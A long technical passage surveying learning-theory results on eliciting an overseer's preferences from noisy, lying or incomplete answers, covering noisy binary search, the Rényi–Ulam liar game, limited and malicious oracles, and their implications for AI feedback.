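Suppose an overseer has a limit on how long an answer should be, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 words, and answers questions about it wrongly 20% of the time. The learner starts by giving every limit in that range equal weight. It asks whether 500 words is too long, and the overseer says yes. Binary search would discard every limit above 500. The learner instead multiplies the weights of limits below 500 by 0.8 and the weights of those above 500 by 0.2, then rescales the weights to add up to one, which puts 80% of the weight on limits below 500.

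The learner next asks about 312 words, the approximate point with half the weight on each side. The overseer says this is fine, and after reweighting, the halfway point moves to 430. If the overseer says 430 is fine too, limits above 500 have 51% of the weight, and the next question is about 512 words. The learner has come back to where it started, although no one told it that the first answer was suspect. The next few answers will probably outweigh the first if it was a slip, or confirm it if it was right.

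According to *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015), Horstein devised this scheme for sending a number over an unreliable line. Burnashev and Zigangirov (1974) analyzed a version of it in *An Interval Estimation Problem for Controlled Observations*, but only in Russian, and computer scientists overlooked the result for decades. They gradually reached a similar result independently. Aslam (1995) traces successive bounds on the number of questions for N candidates in *Noise Tolerant Algorithms for Learning and Searching*. The bounds grow with (log N)², then log N × log log N, then log N.

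### The information bound

A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, and when the teacher makes random errors, some of that bit is noise. The noise takes up

H(v) = −v log2 v − (1 − v) log2(1 − v)

bits, which leaves at most 1 − H(v) bits about the target. At v = 0.2, H(v) is 0.72, so each answer is worth 0.28 bits at best. Identifying one of N candidates takes log2 N bits, so the learner needs about

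log2 N / (1 − H(v))

questions. For a million candidates at v = 0.2, that is about 72, compared with 20 when every answer is right.

Reweighting gets fairly close. In *Noisy (Binary) Searching*, Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański give an algorithm that needs at most (log2 N + log2(1/δ) + 3) / (1 − H(v)) questions on average if every candidate is equally likely at the start. The table compares this with repeat-and-vote for a million ordered candidates and a 5% chance of failure.

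| Chance of a wrong answer | Repeat-and-vote | Reweighting, on average | Information bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | 38 | 28 |
| 10% | 380 | 51 | 38 |
| 20% | 700 | 98 | 72 |
| 30% | 1,500 | 230 | 168 |
| 40% | 6,020 | 938 | 687 |

All three columns rise steeply as the error rate v approaches one half, because the information in an answer shrinks roughly in proportion to (1 − 2v)². No method can avoid this rise. Voting also needs an extra factor of ln(L/δ) because it settles each question separately, and reweighting removes that factor.

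The last column isn't quite a strict lower bound when the learner is allowed to fail. A learner that may be wrong 5% of the time can cut its average number of questions by nearly 5% if it guesses without asking anything in about one run out of twenty. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) turns this trick into an algorithm called SillyBayesianScreeningSearch and proves that the saving can't be much larger. But *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) shows that the learner also needs extra questions to separate the final answer from its two neighbors, about seven in the example with 20% errors.

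### What the learner must be free to ask

The learner can get near the information bound only if its questions split the remaining weight almost in half and it sees each answer before choosing the next question. Both are easy when the candidates are values on a single scale, such as a maximum length, a price, or the amount of extra risk someone would accept for a more useful answer. Some point on the scale then nearly always has about half the weight on each side.

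Most models of preference don't lie along a line. Nowak's *Noisy Generalized Binary Search* studies an extension of binary search in which the learner picks the available question that comes closest to an even split. But there may be no good split. In the earlier shoe example, every useful question separates one secret bundle from about a million others, so nearly every answer is predictable, and reweighting can't make it informative.

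For the tree CP-nets on ten attributes, the information bound at v = 0.2 is about 148 questions, while repeat-and-vote uses 1,950. A learner could get close to 148 if it could divide the 2.4 trillion CP-nets into any two groups and ask which group contains the overseer's preferences, but nobody could answer such a question. The overseer can only compare answers, and comparisons may not split the CP-nets evenly enough to get close to the bound.

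Some richer questions do keep the number of extra questions low. In the graph search that Dereniowski and colleagues also study, the learner proposes a point in a network, and the teacher either confirms it or names a neighboring point closer to the target. The leading term in the number of questions is again log2 N / (1 − H(v)), whatever the shape of the network. This resembles showing someone a draft and asking for one change that would improve it, which many people would find easier than judging a long series of pairs.

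### A fixed number of lies

Random errors always leave the learner some chance of failure. To be certain of success, it needs a limit on the number of wrong answers. Rényi in 1961 and Ulam in 1976 each posed this problem as a game, now called the Rényi–Ulam game. The teacher thinks of one of N objects and answers yes/no questions about it, and may lie up to k times, on any of the questions. The problem is to find how many questions the learner needs to be sure of identifying the object. Ulam asked about the case of a million objects and one lie.

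A counting argument gives a lower bound. Suppose the learner asks q questions. For each object, the teacher can place at most k lies in

C(q,0) + C(q,1) + … + C(q,k)

ways, where C(q,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the q questions. Each of these ways produces a different record of answers. Records for two different objects can never be the same, or the learner couldn't tell which object was right. Only 2^q records exist, so

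2^q ≥ N × (C(q,0) + C(q,1) + … + C(q,k)).

With one lie, the sum is q + 1. For a million objects, 24 questions are too few, because 2^24 / 25 is about 671,000. With 25 questions, 2^25 / 26 is about 1.29 million, which is large enough.

*A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short proof that 25 questions are enough, which Pelc first proved in 1987. The learner numbers the objects in binary and asks for each of the 20 digits once. Five questions then remain to distinguish between 21 possibilities, one that fits all the answers and 20 that each fit all but one.

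The learner next asks whether the object is in a group made up of the perfect fit and 11 of the others. If the teacher says no, the perfect fit is possible only if this answer was the lie. Whichever remaining object is correct, the teacher has already lied, so all later answers must be true. At most 16 objects remain, and four truthful answers are enough to find the right one. If the teacher says yes, the learner repeats this step with a smaller group.

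Protecting against one lie therefore takes five extra questions. Asking every question twice, and a third time when the two answers disagree, would take up to 41 questions in total. The saving again comes from using later questions to check earlier answers. The counting bound gives a minimum total of 29 questions for two lies and 33 for three. Each extra lie adds about log2 log2 N questions, or roughly four here. *LIAR!* (Spencer, 2003) gives a formula showing that the counting bound is nearly exact for any fixed number of lies when q is large.

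The group questions are less natural than the digit questions because a group can be any scattered set of objects. But *On the Multi-Interval Ulam-Rényi Game* (2017) proves that with three lies and a large enough range of numbers, the learner can match the best possible strategy using groups of at most four unbroken intervals.

### A limited share of lies

People make more mistakes as they answer more questions, so a limit on the share of wrong answers is more realistic than a limit of one mistake. Spencer and Winkler (1992) found in *Three Thresholds for a Liar* that the largest share the learner can tolerate depends on the rules.

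| When the learner chooses its questions | Limit on wrong answers | The share must be below |
|---|---|---|
| All in advance, and the teacher sees them all before answering | A share of the total | 1/4 |
| One at a time, after each answer | A share of the total | 1/3 |
| One at a time, after each answer | A share of the answers so far, at every point | 1/2 |

*On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 1991) gives the full conditions. Below each threshold, a number of questions proportional to log N is enough, provided the learner may ask about any group of candidates. Above it, the teacher can defeat every strategy once there are more than a few candidates. Asking more questions doesn't help, because it also allows the teacher more lies.

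The limit of 1/4 comes from how well a fixed list of questions can separate candidates. Each question divides the candidates into two groups, and with many candidates it separates at most about half of all pairs. Some pair must therefore have the same true answers on at least about half the list. The teacher finds such a pair and lies on half of the questions that separate them, which is at most about a quarter of the list, so both candidates fit the answers equally well.

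When the learner chooses questions one at a time, it can notice that two candidates have about the same number of answers against them and ask only questions that separate them. The teacher then has to keep lying to stop the learner from ruling one out. But the learner can't do this for three candidates at once, because any yes/no question puts at least two of them on the same side. Gupta and Zhang, in *List Decoding Bounds for Binary Codes with Noiseless Feedback*, use this to explain the limit of 1/3. Suppose the learner has q questions. At first, the teacher always gives the answer that counts against the smaller group, so each answer contradicts at most one of the three candidates. If the candidate with the second-fewest contradictions reaches about q/3, the teacher switches to answers that never count against that candidate. Too few questions then remain to push the candidate with the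 fewest contradictions past about q/3. Two candidates therefore finish with at most about q/3 contradictions each, and a learner that has to allow for that many lies can't choose between them.

Sometimes a shortlist is enough, for instance if someone else can make the final choice. Gupta and Zhang show that a learner that only has to narrow the candidates to two can tolerate any share of wrong answers below 3/7, or about 43%.

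Under the third rule, the teacher can't tell all the lies early on. If no more than 40% of the answers so far may be wrong, the first two must be true, and if the learner starts by repeating one question, the majority answer is always right. The learner can settle that question, then the next, and so on. But each true answer lets the teacher lie more later. With a limit of 20%, a teacher who has given 1,000 true answers may lie 250 times in a row. Repeating a question 39 times, which worked against random errors, would then be useless.

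Aslam calculates how quickly the number of answers grows when the learner settles each question by majority. Each new question multiplies the total so far by 1/(1 − 2r), where r is the permitted share of wrong answers. For 20 questions and r = 0.2, the total is roughly 27,000. Aslam reduces this to a multiple of log N by treating the search as a game with counters on a numbered track. Each candidate has a counter, which moves forward one space whenever an answer contradicts that candidate and is removed once it passes the permitted number of wrong answers. The learner picks questions that divide the counters evenly at every position on the track. This is close to reweighting, since a candidate's weight also depends only on how many answers have contradicted it.

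Restricting the questions can undo these guarantees. Suppose an overseer has ten unrelated yes/no preferences and the learner can ask about only one at a time. An overseer who can choose which answers are false will put all the lies on the same preference. A theorem of Dhagat and colleagues implies that the learner can then be certain only if fewer than 1/11 of the answers are wrong, compared with 1/3 when the questions are unrestricted. Asking about combinations of preferences would raise the limit back to 1/3, but the most effective of these questions ask whether an odd number of items on a list are true, and few people would answer them reliably.

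### Do people meet these assumptions?

The formula for repeat-and-vote requires the error rate on every question to stay below a fixed ceiling that is clearly under one half. People's answers don't meet this condition. In the kidney studies, people were almost perfectly consistent on easy choices but wavered on close ones. In the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same pattern, the teacher picks the worse of two options 47.5% of the time when their utilities differ by 0.1. Settling fifty questions that close would take more than 5,500 repeats of each, and halving a small difference roughly quadruples the number of repeats.

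A wrong answer on a close call can matter when the learner draws a wider conclusion from it. Little is lost if the learner uses the answer only to choose between those two options, since they are nearly equally good. Suppose the overseer strongly wants a warning on answers that recommend a course of action and is almost indifferent about warnings elsewhere. In the CP-net search for the parent attribute, the overseer's choice is then nearly random whenever "recommends action" is set to "no". If the overseer carelessly chooses "warning" in one of these questions, the search moves to the wrong half of the attributes. The learner might conclude that warnings depend on formal tone, and leave them off informal answers that recommend action, where the overseer cares most.

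Searching for a threshold raises the same difficulty, because the questions get harder as the search nears it. An overseer with a limit of around 400 words will be sure about 100 words and about 900, but may answer inconsistently about 395. In Karp and Kleinberg's 2007 model, the chance of a "too long" answer can rise gradually with length. The learner only has to find a length at which that chance is within ε of one half, rather than an exact limit, which many people probably don't have.

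Gretta and Price explain that ordinary reweighting can fail here because the learner drifts among lengths near the limit without ever becoming confident in one of them. Because of this drifting, a reasonable share of the lengths it has asked about must be close to the limit. Their remedy is to take a few evenly spaced entries from the sorted list of those lengths and run a slower, safer search on them. With a million candidates and ε = 0.1, the main part of the total is the 687 questions that the table gives for a constant 40% error rate.

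In this model, a better growth rate doesn't always mean fewer questions. Karp and Kleinberg's two algorithms avoid the extra log log N factor of plain repetition, but Gretta and Price estimate that the better one needs fewer questions than repetition only when the number of candidates has about a hundred billion digits. In simulations, their own algorithm needed fewer questions than repetition with 1,000 or more candidates, and 2.3 times fewer with a billion.

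Assuming that errors are independent is no safer than assuming a fixed error rate. Someone who hears the same question 39 times in an afternoon will remember their previous answer, and if they misunderstood the question, they will repeat the error every time. Teh and Goldberg note that their result doesn't cover correlated or strategic answers. Developers can avoid tiring one person by asking 39 different people, but this changes what the vote measures. If people want different things, the majority answer is the preference of the larger group and may be wrong for everyone else.

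The requirement to choose each question after seeing the last answer is easier to relax. Labelers usually receive questions in batches, and Dumitriu and Spencer (2005), in *The Two-Batch Liar Game over an Arbitrary Channel*, prove that with a fixed number of lies and many questions, two batches work almost as well as choosing questions one at a time. But if all the questions go out in a single batch and a fixed share of the answers may be wrong, the share that can be tolerated drops to 1/4.

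The thresholds for lies allow any pattern of wrong answers, including repeated and systematic ones, but they apply to the share of wrong answers among the questions the learner asks. An overseer who misjudges 5% of ordinary pairs may misjudge nearly all the pairs in some narrow area, such as pairs where a confident tone hides a mistake. If an early error leads an adaptive learner into that area, it will ask more and more of its questions there, and the share of wrong answers can climb past a third. A low error rate on a random sample of pairs is therefore weak evidence that an overseer will stay below the threshold.

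## What can be learned when the teacher cannot answer the borderline cases?

In 1992, Lang and Baum tried to train a neural network to recognize handwritten digits by having an algorithm generate images and ask people what they showed. Many of the images were ambiguous, such as a shape midway between a 5 and a 7. According to Angluin and colleagues, people labeled these so inconsistently that the attempt failed. In earlier tests, Baum and Lang had used a fixed target network to classify the examples, so people didn't have to label ambiguous images.

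### Why useful questions are often hard to answer

Asking about blurs was reasonable because a shape near the boundary helps to show where 5s end and 7s begin, whereas a clear 5 adds little once the algorithm can predict its label. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, illustrates the benefit with 400 artificial points from two overlapping groups. A model trained on 30 randomly chosen points classifies 70% of the rest correctly. With the same number of labels, accuracy rises to 90% when the learner picks the points it is least sure about. The gain is smaller on real text. After 30 labels, a learner that picked doubtful cases could tell baseball messages from hockey messages 81% of the time, compared with 73% for one that picked at random.

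Both tests used existing labels. People asked to label the same doubtful cases might have made more mistakes, which would shrink or even reverse the gain.

But the learner and the teacher aren't always unsure about the same cases. At the start, the learner is unsure about cases that anyone would find easy, so it can ask about those. The problem arises later, when the learner has only borderline cases left to ask about, as in the search for a length limit. For preferences, these are pairs of answers that the overseer finds almost equally good.

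One remedy Settles describes is to choose questions from a pool of real cases instead of inventing them. This avoids images with no recognizable symbol, but some real 5s look a lot like 7s, and a learner that searches for doubtful cases will find them. Labels can also come from something other than a person. Settles describes a laboratory robot that invents its own experiments on yeast, each combining a mutant with a mixture of nutrients, and observes whether the yeast grows. Its materials cost a hundredth as much as those for randomly generated experiments would have. Such experiments give a result even when the mixture is odd, but they can't establish what an overseer values.

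### What counts as success when answers are missing?

Lang and Baum's failure led Angluin and colleagues to define the limited oracle, a teacher who either answers correctly or says "I don't know". An adversary chooses which questions the teacher can't answer. The model makes the strong assumption that people can tell when they don't know the answer, but people in the digit experiment gave labels that they later contradicted.

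When the teacher can't judge some cases, the learner's success can be defined in two ways. Strict success requires the final model to classify every case correctly, including those the teacher couldn't judge. Nonstrict success counts only the other cases. A learner that can ask only about single cases can't guarantee strict success, because two possible targets may differ only on cases where the teacher says "I don't know".

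An "I don't know" can mean either that there is no clear answer or that there is one but the person can't work it out, and the nonstrict standard treats the two alike. Angluin and colleagues defend the standard by arguing that if a person can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter what the model calls it. This is convincing when the overseer is torn between two acceptable tones for an email, but much less so when the overseer can't tell whether code has a security flaw, because the code either has one or doesn't, and a wrong guess could do a lot of harm.

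### Finding a single checklist

The main results concern rules called monotone DNF (disjunctive normal form) formulas. Such a rule is a set of checklists, and a case is acceptable if it meets every item on at least one of them. For instance, an overseer might accept an answer that cites sources and admits uncertainty, or one that is short and carries a warning. "Monotone" means that a checklist can require a feature but can't forbid one, so adding a feature never makes an acceptable answer unacceptable. If the overseer rejects an answer, the learner can therefore infer that every answer with only some of its features is unacceptable too.

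Angluin and colleagues present an algorithm called Delimit that uses such inferences to learn despite missing answers. Their example has four variables, which could stand for whether a chatbot's answer cites sources, admits uncertainty, is short and is formal. The overseer has one checklist, which requires an answer to cite sources and admit uncertainty. The learner knows there is only one checklist, but not what is on it. Angluin and colleagues don't specify the last two replies in the table, so the ones shown are one possibility.

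| Question | Features of the answer | Overseer's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources, uncertainty, short, formal | Acceptable |
| 2 | Uncertainty, short, formal | Not acceptable |
| 3 | Sources, short, formal | Don't know |
| 4 | Sources, uncertainty, formal | Acceptable |
| 5 | Sources, formal | Don't know |
| 6 | Sources, uncertainty | Don't know |
| 7 | Sources | Don't know |
| 8 | Sources, short | Not acceptable |
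| 9 | Sources, uncertainty, short | Acceptable |

The learner starts with the answer that has every feature and removes one feature at a time. The second reply shows that sources are essential, so the learner never again asks about an answer without them. The fourth shows that an answer can be acceptable without being short, so the learner tries removing more features from that answer.

The learner now asks about an answer with the formal tone removed, and the overseer doesn't know whether it is acceptable. A perfect reply would have been "acceptable", and the learner would soon have finished. Delimit then asks about answers with even fewer features, in case one of them gets a definite reply, but none does. After seven questions, four checklists remain possible: sources alone, sources and uncertainty, sources and formal tone, or all three.

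Next the learner works upward from these candidates, looking for a rejected answer that would have met one of them. In question 8, the overseer rejects a short answer with sources, so sources alone aren't enough. In question 9, the overseer accepts an answer that isn't formal, which rules out both candidates that require a formal tone. Only "sources and uncertainty" is left, so the learner has found the right checklist even though the overseer couldn't judge the answer that exactly meets it.

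Suppose the overseer had said "I don't know" to question 9 as well. Three candidates would then fit every definite reply, and the learner could return any of them. It might choose "sources and formal tone", which accepts formal answers that cite sources but hide uncertainty. The overseer would have rejected those answers if able to judge them. This still counts as success by the nonstrict standard, because the checklist is wrong only on answers the overseer couldn't judge.

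### What each missing answer costs

With n features and l replies of "I don't know", the learner needs at most

nl + n + 1

questions to find a single checklist, by the nonstrict standard. If the overseer can answer everything, that comes to n + 1. The learner asks about the complete answer, then tries removing each feature once. For ten features this is 11 questions, which is close to the minimum of 10 for telling 1,024 possible checklists apart.

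With n features, each "I don't know" adds at most n questions: the unanswered one and up to n − 1 more about answers that differ in one feature from the one it asked about. With ten features and five omissions, the total is at most 50 + 10 + 1 = 61 questions, wherever the omissions fall. This is a small fraction of the 1,024 possible answers.

Angluin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can get by with far fewer questions in the worst case. Suppose the overseer's checklist has eight of the ten features, and the overseer says "I don't know" about the complete answer and about each of the ten answers that lack one feature. That makes 11 omissions. There are 45 answers that lack exactly two features, and the only acceptable one has just the eight on the checklist. The earlier replies don't help the learner choose among the 45, so it has to try them one at a time. The overseer can reject 43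 of them and still leave two possibilities, which forces a 44th question. Together with the 11 omissions, that makes at least 55 questions, compared with an upper bound of 121.

Real overseers are unlikely to leave gaps in this pattern. An overseer would have to be unable to judge an answer with every desirable feature, or any answer lacking just one, yet confidently reject answers lacking two. Most people would find the complete answer the easiest to judge. The lower bound applies to guarantees that must hold for every pattern of gaps, and gaps that really do lie near the boundary may hinder learning less.

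The assumption that extra features never hurt is a bigger limitation in practice. A monotone rule can't represent the overseer from earlier who wants warnings on answers that recommend action but dislikes them elsewhere. CP-nets can represent such preferences, and researchers have also studied learning them from a teacher who leaves some questions unanswered.

### More than one checklist

When the overseer has several checklists, finding the first is no harder than before, but to discover another, the learner must find an acceptable answer that meets none of the checklists it already has. If it can ask only about single answers, this may take a great many questions. The bound for k checklists is proportional to kn^k + n²l. With three checklists and ten features, the first term alone is 3,000, so asking about all 1,024 possible answers would be quicker.

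Equivalence queries remove the need for this search. The learner proposes its current list of checklists, starting with an empty list that rejects everything. If a checklist is missing, the teacher names an acceptable answer that the proposal rejects. The learner runs Delimit from that answer and adds all the resulting candidates to its proposal. If the teacher later names an unacceptable answer that the proposal accepts, the learner deletes every candidate that this answer meets.

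With n features, m checklists and l omissions, this takes at most n(m + l) questions about single answers. It also takes m + 1 equivalence queries under the nonstrict standard, or m + l + 1 under the strict one. For ten features, three checklists and five omissions, that is at most 80 questions about single answers, plus four equivalence queries under the nonstrict standard or nine under the strict one. The strict standard requires more equivalence queries because the learner has to remove candidates that are wrong only about cases the overseer couldn't judge.

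All of this depends on correct replies to equivalence queries. Under the strict standard, a person who said "I don't know" about an answer might later have to produce that same answer as a counterexample, with the right label. This makes little sense if both replies come from one person's judgment. Angluin and Slonim (1994), in *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, suggest a more plausible arrangement. The learner predicts a series of cases, events reveal the right label for each, and a teacher who knows only some of the labels helps. For example, an overseer might be unable to say whether a piece of code is safe, and a later break-in would supply the counterexample. The learner would get its strict guarantee, but only by making mistakes on real cases.

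### Gaps at random

How much missing answers hinder learning depends heavily on which cases go unanswered. In Angluin and Slonim's model, a separate coin toss for each case decides in advance whether the teacher can ever judge it. With up to half the answers missing, their algorithm still learns m checklists over n features, using an expected number of questions proportional to mn². For three checklists and 30 features, mn² is 2,700, while there are about a billion possible cases to ask about.

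The method works because an overseer is unlikely to fail to answer every useful question in the same area. As before, the learner starts from an acceptable answer and removes features for as long as the overseer keeps accepting the result. Suppose the learner gets stuck at an answer with at least two more features than the checklist requires. Removing either of those two would leave an acceptable answer, so the overseer must have said "I don't know" when asked about each removal. When half the answers are missing, the chance of this is at most one in four. The search can get stuck in several places, but Angluin and Slonim show that the chances add up to at most one half.

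At least half of all searches therefore end within one feature of a real checklist. The learner adds to its proposal, as possible checklists, the answer where it got stuck and every answer for which the teacher said "I don't know". The real checklist is usually among them, and counterexamples later remove the wrong ones. Finding all m checklists takes at most 2m searches on average.

When more answers are missing, the learner has to search further before it gives up. With up to 72% missing, it has to try removing two features at once, and the expected number of questions grows like mn³. The exponent keeps rising as more answers go missing. Bshouty and Eiron (2002), in *Learning Monotone DNF from a Teacher That Almost Does Not Answer Membership Queries*, avoid this with an algorithm whose expected number of questions grows with the square of mn/(1 − p), where p is the share of missing answers.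 The learner can therefore succeed even when the teacher hardly ever answers, although it needs many more questions. They also show that little further improvement is possible, because a method that worked with a teacher who answered much less often could learn from equivalence queries alone.

Some rules that forbid features can also be learned despite random gaps in the teacher's answers. Goldman and Mathias, in *Learning k-term DNF Formulas with an Incomplete Oracle*, give an efficient algorithm for learning rules made up of a fixed number of checklists, which can include items such as "carries no warning". Two such checklists can describe the overseer who wants warnings only on answers that recommend action.

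Angluin and Slonim acknowledge that random gaps are unrealistic, and that a teacher would more naturally be unsure about cases close to the border. They used random gaps largely because these are easier to analyze. The difference matters a great deal here because the argument above depends on the overseer's doubts about similar answers being independent. A person who can't judge one borderline answer probably can't judge similar ones either.

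### Gaps that follow a pattern

Two other models describe people's uncertainty more realistically. In *Learning from a Consistently Ignorant Teacher* (Frazier, Goldman and colleagues, 1994), the teacher may not say "I don't know" about a case if the definite answers already imply how to judge it. The overseer in the table breaks this rule by rejecting a short answer with sources while claiming not to know about a longer one with sources and nothing else. The longer answer has the same features except brevity, and extra features never hurt, so it must be unacceptable too.

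In return for this consistency, the learner's final model must label every case "acceptable", "not acceptable" or "don't know" exactly as the teacher would. Frazier and colleagues represent such a teacher as a group of rules. The teacher accepts a case if every rule accepts it, rejects it if every rule rejects it, and answers "don't know" otherwise. Such a teacher could be a committee, or one person torn between several standards.

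An overseer who can't judge any answer about medical dosages may leave thousands of gaps, which would make a bound that grows with each gap useless. But a few rules may be enough to describe all of those gaps, so a bound that grows with the number of rules can be much more practical. Frazier and colleagues give efficient algorithms for several such cases, including a fixed number of monotone DNF rules. The resulting model would also suit AI oversight better than one that fills the gaps arbitrarily, because a system could pass a "don't know" case to a specialist.

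The other model allows for teachers who don't notice when they can't judge a case reliably. *Learning with unreliable boundary queries* (Blum, Chalasani and colleagues, 1995) lets questions near the boundary get either a wrong answer or a "don't care". The learner can still learn some kinds of rule, including one that accepts a case when two weighted scores both pass their thresholds, such as a rule that an answer must be both helpful enough and safe enough. This result extends an algorithm by Baum and allows for the kind of unreliable answers that made the digit experiment fail.

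The guarantee assumes that none of the cases the model will face come from the unreliable region, so errors there never affect the result. This assumption is reasonable for handwritten digits, because people rarely write a shape halfway between a 5 and a 7. It is harder to accept for a chatbot, whose users ask about borderline matters every day and sometimes look for the boundary on purpose.

### Should overseers be able to say "I don't know"?

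In the worst case, a learner does at least as well when the teacher can omit an answer as when the teacher must guess. Angluin and colleagues point out that a learner built to cope with wrong answers can replace each "I don't know" with an arbitrary answer. This holds for the strict standard, and only if overseers reserve "I don't know" for cases they might otherwise have got wrong.

Letting the overseer say "I don't know" can also save many questions. Suppose an overseer is unsure about 20% of questions, scattered at random, and always right about the rest. If the overseer has to answer and guesses by coin toss when unsure, 10% of answers will be wrong. By the information bound given earlier, finding one of a million candidates then takes about 38 questions. If the overseer can say "I don't know" when unsure, the learner can trust every definite answer. It needs 20 of these, which takes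 25 questions on average. For an overseer who is unsure 40% of the time, the search takes about 72 questions with forced answers and 33 with the option.

Letting overseers answer "I don't know" stops helping if they do so when they would have guessed well. With 20% of questions in doubt, the option breaks even when about 85% of the guesses would have been right. Above that, the learner loses more information from missing correct guesses than it gains by avoiding wrong ones. A developer can avoid this trade-off by asking for a best guess and a separate note of doubt, since the learner can then give doubtful guesses less weight or ignore them.

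Which cases the teacher skips matters more than how many. Angluin and Slonim describe an adversary who refuses to judge any case that has both of two particular features, which is a quarter of all cases. If every true checklist requires both features, every acceptable case falls in that quarter, so questions about single cases never produce a "yes". The learner must then rely on equivalence queries alone, and the number it needs grows exponentially. An overseer could create the same pattern without bad intent by skipping every answer that contains code and deals with security, out of doubt or to save effort.

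Developers should check which features the skipped cases share, because the number of skipped questions won't show whether those cases cluster. If they do, asking the same overseer more questions won't supply the missing answers, and developers will need someone who can judge those cases or a test that can settle them.

The "I don't know" option also doesn't prevent mistakes that overseers make confidently. It may remove some of the non-attitudes described earlier, because a person with no opinion could say so. But an overseer who is persuaded by a confident tone has no reason to choose it.

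## What if asking again brings the same wrong answer?

Suppose an overseer believes that an answer cites sources only if it contains links. This overseer will reject a carefully referenced answer without links every time the learner asks about it. If the learner asks 39 times and takes the majority reply, it will still be wrong, because all 39 replies will be the same. Kriķis (1998) points out in *Learning from Different Teachers and Imperfect Queries* that even one such error may cause an algorithm designed for perfect answers to return a wrong rule or run forever, rather than return a rule that is nearly right.

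The learner has to ask the overseer different questions that depend on the same underlying rule. Suppose extra good features never make an answer worse. An overseer who accepts a short answer with sources would then contradict themselves by rejecting one that has both of those features and other good ones. When two replies conflict like this, at least one is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. To find out, the learner needs either a more reliable source of information or enough related replies for the correct ones to outnumber the wrong one.

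### Trusting counterexamples over answers

The malicious-oracle algorithm of Angluin and colleagues learns the sets of checklists described in the previous section. It works even if some of the overseer's answers about single cases are wrong, but it requires every reply to an equivalence query to be correct.

1. Propose the current list of checklists, starting with an empty list that rejects everything. Stop if the teacher accepts the proposal. Otherwise, record the counterexample and its correct label.
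2. If the counterexample is an acceptable answer that the proposal rejects, remove its features one at a time for as long as the result still seems acceptable. Add the remaining features to the proposal as a new checklist.
3. During step 2, consult the recorded counterexamples before asking the overseer anything. A case that has every feature of a recorded acceptable answer must be acceptable. A case whose features all appear in a recorded unacceptable answer must be unacceptable. Ask the overseer only if the records don't settle it.
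4. If the counterexample is an unacceptable answer that the proposal accepts, delete every checklist that it meets.

Suppose an overseer has a single checklist, which requires an answer to cite sources and admit uncertainty. The other two features, brevity and a formal tone, are not on the checklist. Suppose also that the overseer wrongly accepts one case, a short, formal answer that cites sources but hides uncertainty.

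The learner proposes the empty list, and the teacher names the answer with all four features as a counterexample. The learner tries removing sources, and the overseer says no. It tries removing uncertainty, and the overseer wrongly says yes. The overseer says no to any further removal, so the learner adds the checklist "sources, short, formal". When it proposes this, the teacher replies that the answer with exactly those three features is unacceptable. The learner deletes the checklist and keeps the counterexample.

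The proposal is empty again, and the teacher again names the complete answer. This time the learner doesn't ask about removing uncertainty, because the record already settles that. It removes brevity and then the formal tone, both with the overseer's approval, which leaves "sources, uncertainty", and the teacher accepts this. The whole search takes four proposals and nine different questions about single answers. With a perfect overseer, it would have taken two proposals and eight questions.

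### Why the errors run out

Each unacceptable counterexample corrects at least one wrong reply. A proposal that accepts the counterexample must contain a checklist that the counterexample meets. The learner added that checklist because the overseer had called an answer with only those features acceptable. But the counterexample has all of those features and is still unacceptable, so the smaller answer must be unacceptable too. From now on, the recorded counterexample overrides the overseer's wrong reply. An overseer who gives l wrong replies can therefore cause at most l counterexamples of this kind.

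Wrongly rejecting an acceptable answer can cause more trouble. Suppose the overseer rejects the answer that has only sources and uncertainty. Every reply then fits a rule with two longer checklists, one that also requires brevity and one that also requires a formal tone, so no question about a single answer can expose the mistake. The learner discovers the mistake only when the teacher names the rejected answer as a counterexample, and by then the learner may have added both longer checklists. With n features, one false rejection can produce up to n unnecessary checklists.

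For n features, m checklists and l wrong replies, the learner sees at most m + l(n + 1) counterexamples. The number of questions about single answers grows like mn² + ln³. With 30 features, three checklists and five wrong replies, the worst case is 158 counterexamples and about 71,000 questions. With five omissions instead of five wrong replies, it is eight counterexamples and 240 questions. Angluin and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm could bring the numbers for wrong replies closer to those for omissions.

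The algorithm treats every counterexample as correct, so it has no protection against a wrong one. If the teacher mistakenly labels the complete answer unacceptable, the learner will infer that nearly everything else is unacceptable too.

### Mistake or exception?

Angluin and colleagues also show how to convert many other algorithms that need perfect answers into ones that can cope with persistent lies. The conversion works for classes of rules that are closed under finite exceptions, which here means that reversing a rule's verdict on a few cases always gives another rule in the class that isn't much longer. Decision trees, which reach a verdict through a series of yes/no tests, are one example, because reversing the verdict on a single case takes at most n extra tests.

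The converted learner runs the original algorithm as if every answer were true. When a counterexample contradicts an earlier answer, the learner keeps only the counterexamples and restarts, using them in place of the overseer's answers. Each restart permanently removes one lie, so l lies can cause at most l restarts.

A run can't go on forever, because the overseer's answers, including the lies, describe a rule that the algorithm can learn. This rule is the target rule with a few verdicts reversed. If the algorithm proposes it, the teacher can offer only the cases the overseer lied about as counterexamples.

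Checklists of desirable features aren't closed under finite exceptions, because reversing one verdict can break the assumption that extra features never hurt. Angluin and colleagues therefore attach a table of exceptions to the checklists. Their algorithm learns both when the overseer answers correctly and the target has at most a known number of exceptions. The learner deletes a checklist only when the number of unacceptable counterexamples that satisfy it exceeds the permitted number of exceptions. Until then, the checklist might be right and all of those counterexamples might be exceptions.

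A learner that sees only the overseer's answers can't tell a lie from an exception. Suppose the overseer rejects an answer that meets all their usual standards. They may have misread it, or they may have had a good reason that those standards leave out. In the theory, counterexamples distinguish the two, because they match the overseer's answer if it is an exception and contradict it if it is a lie. Without a reliable source of counterexamples, a developer who smooths away unusual answers as noise may be removing something the overseer cares about.

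### Are lies harder to handle than omissions?

Under the strict standard, lies are at least as hard to handle as omissions, and Angluin and colleagues constructed a class of rules for which lies are much harder. In a food version of their construction, a person is allergic to exactly five of 20 ingredients, and each of the 15,504 possible sets of five has a numbered card. The learner has to identify the five ingredients and the matching card.

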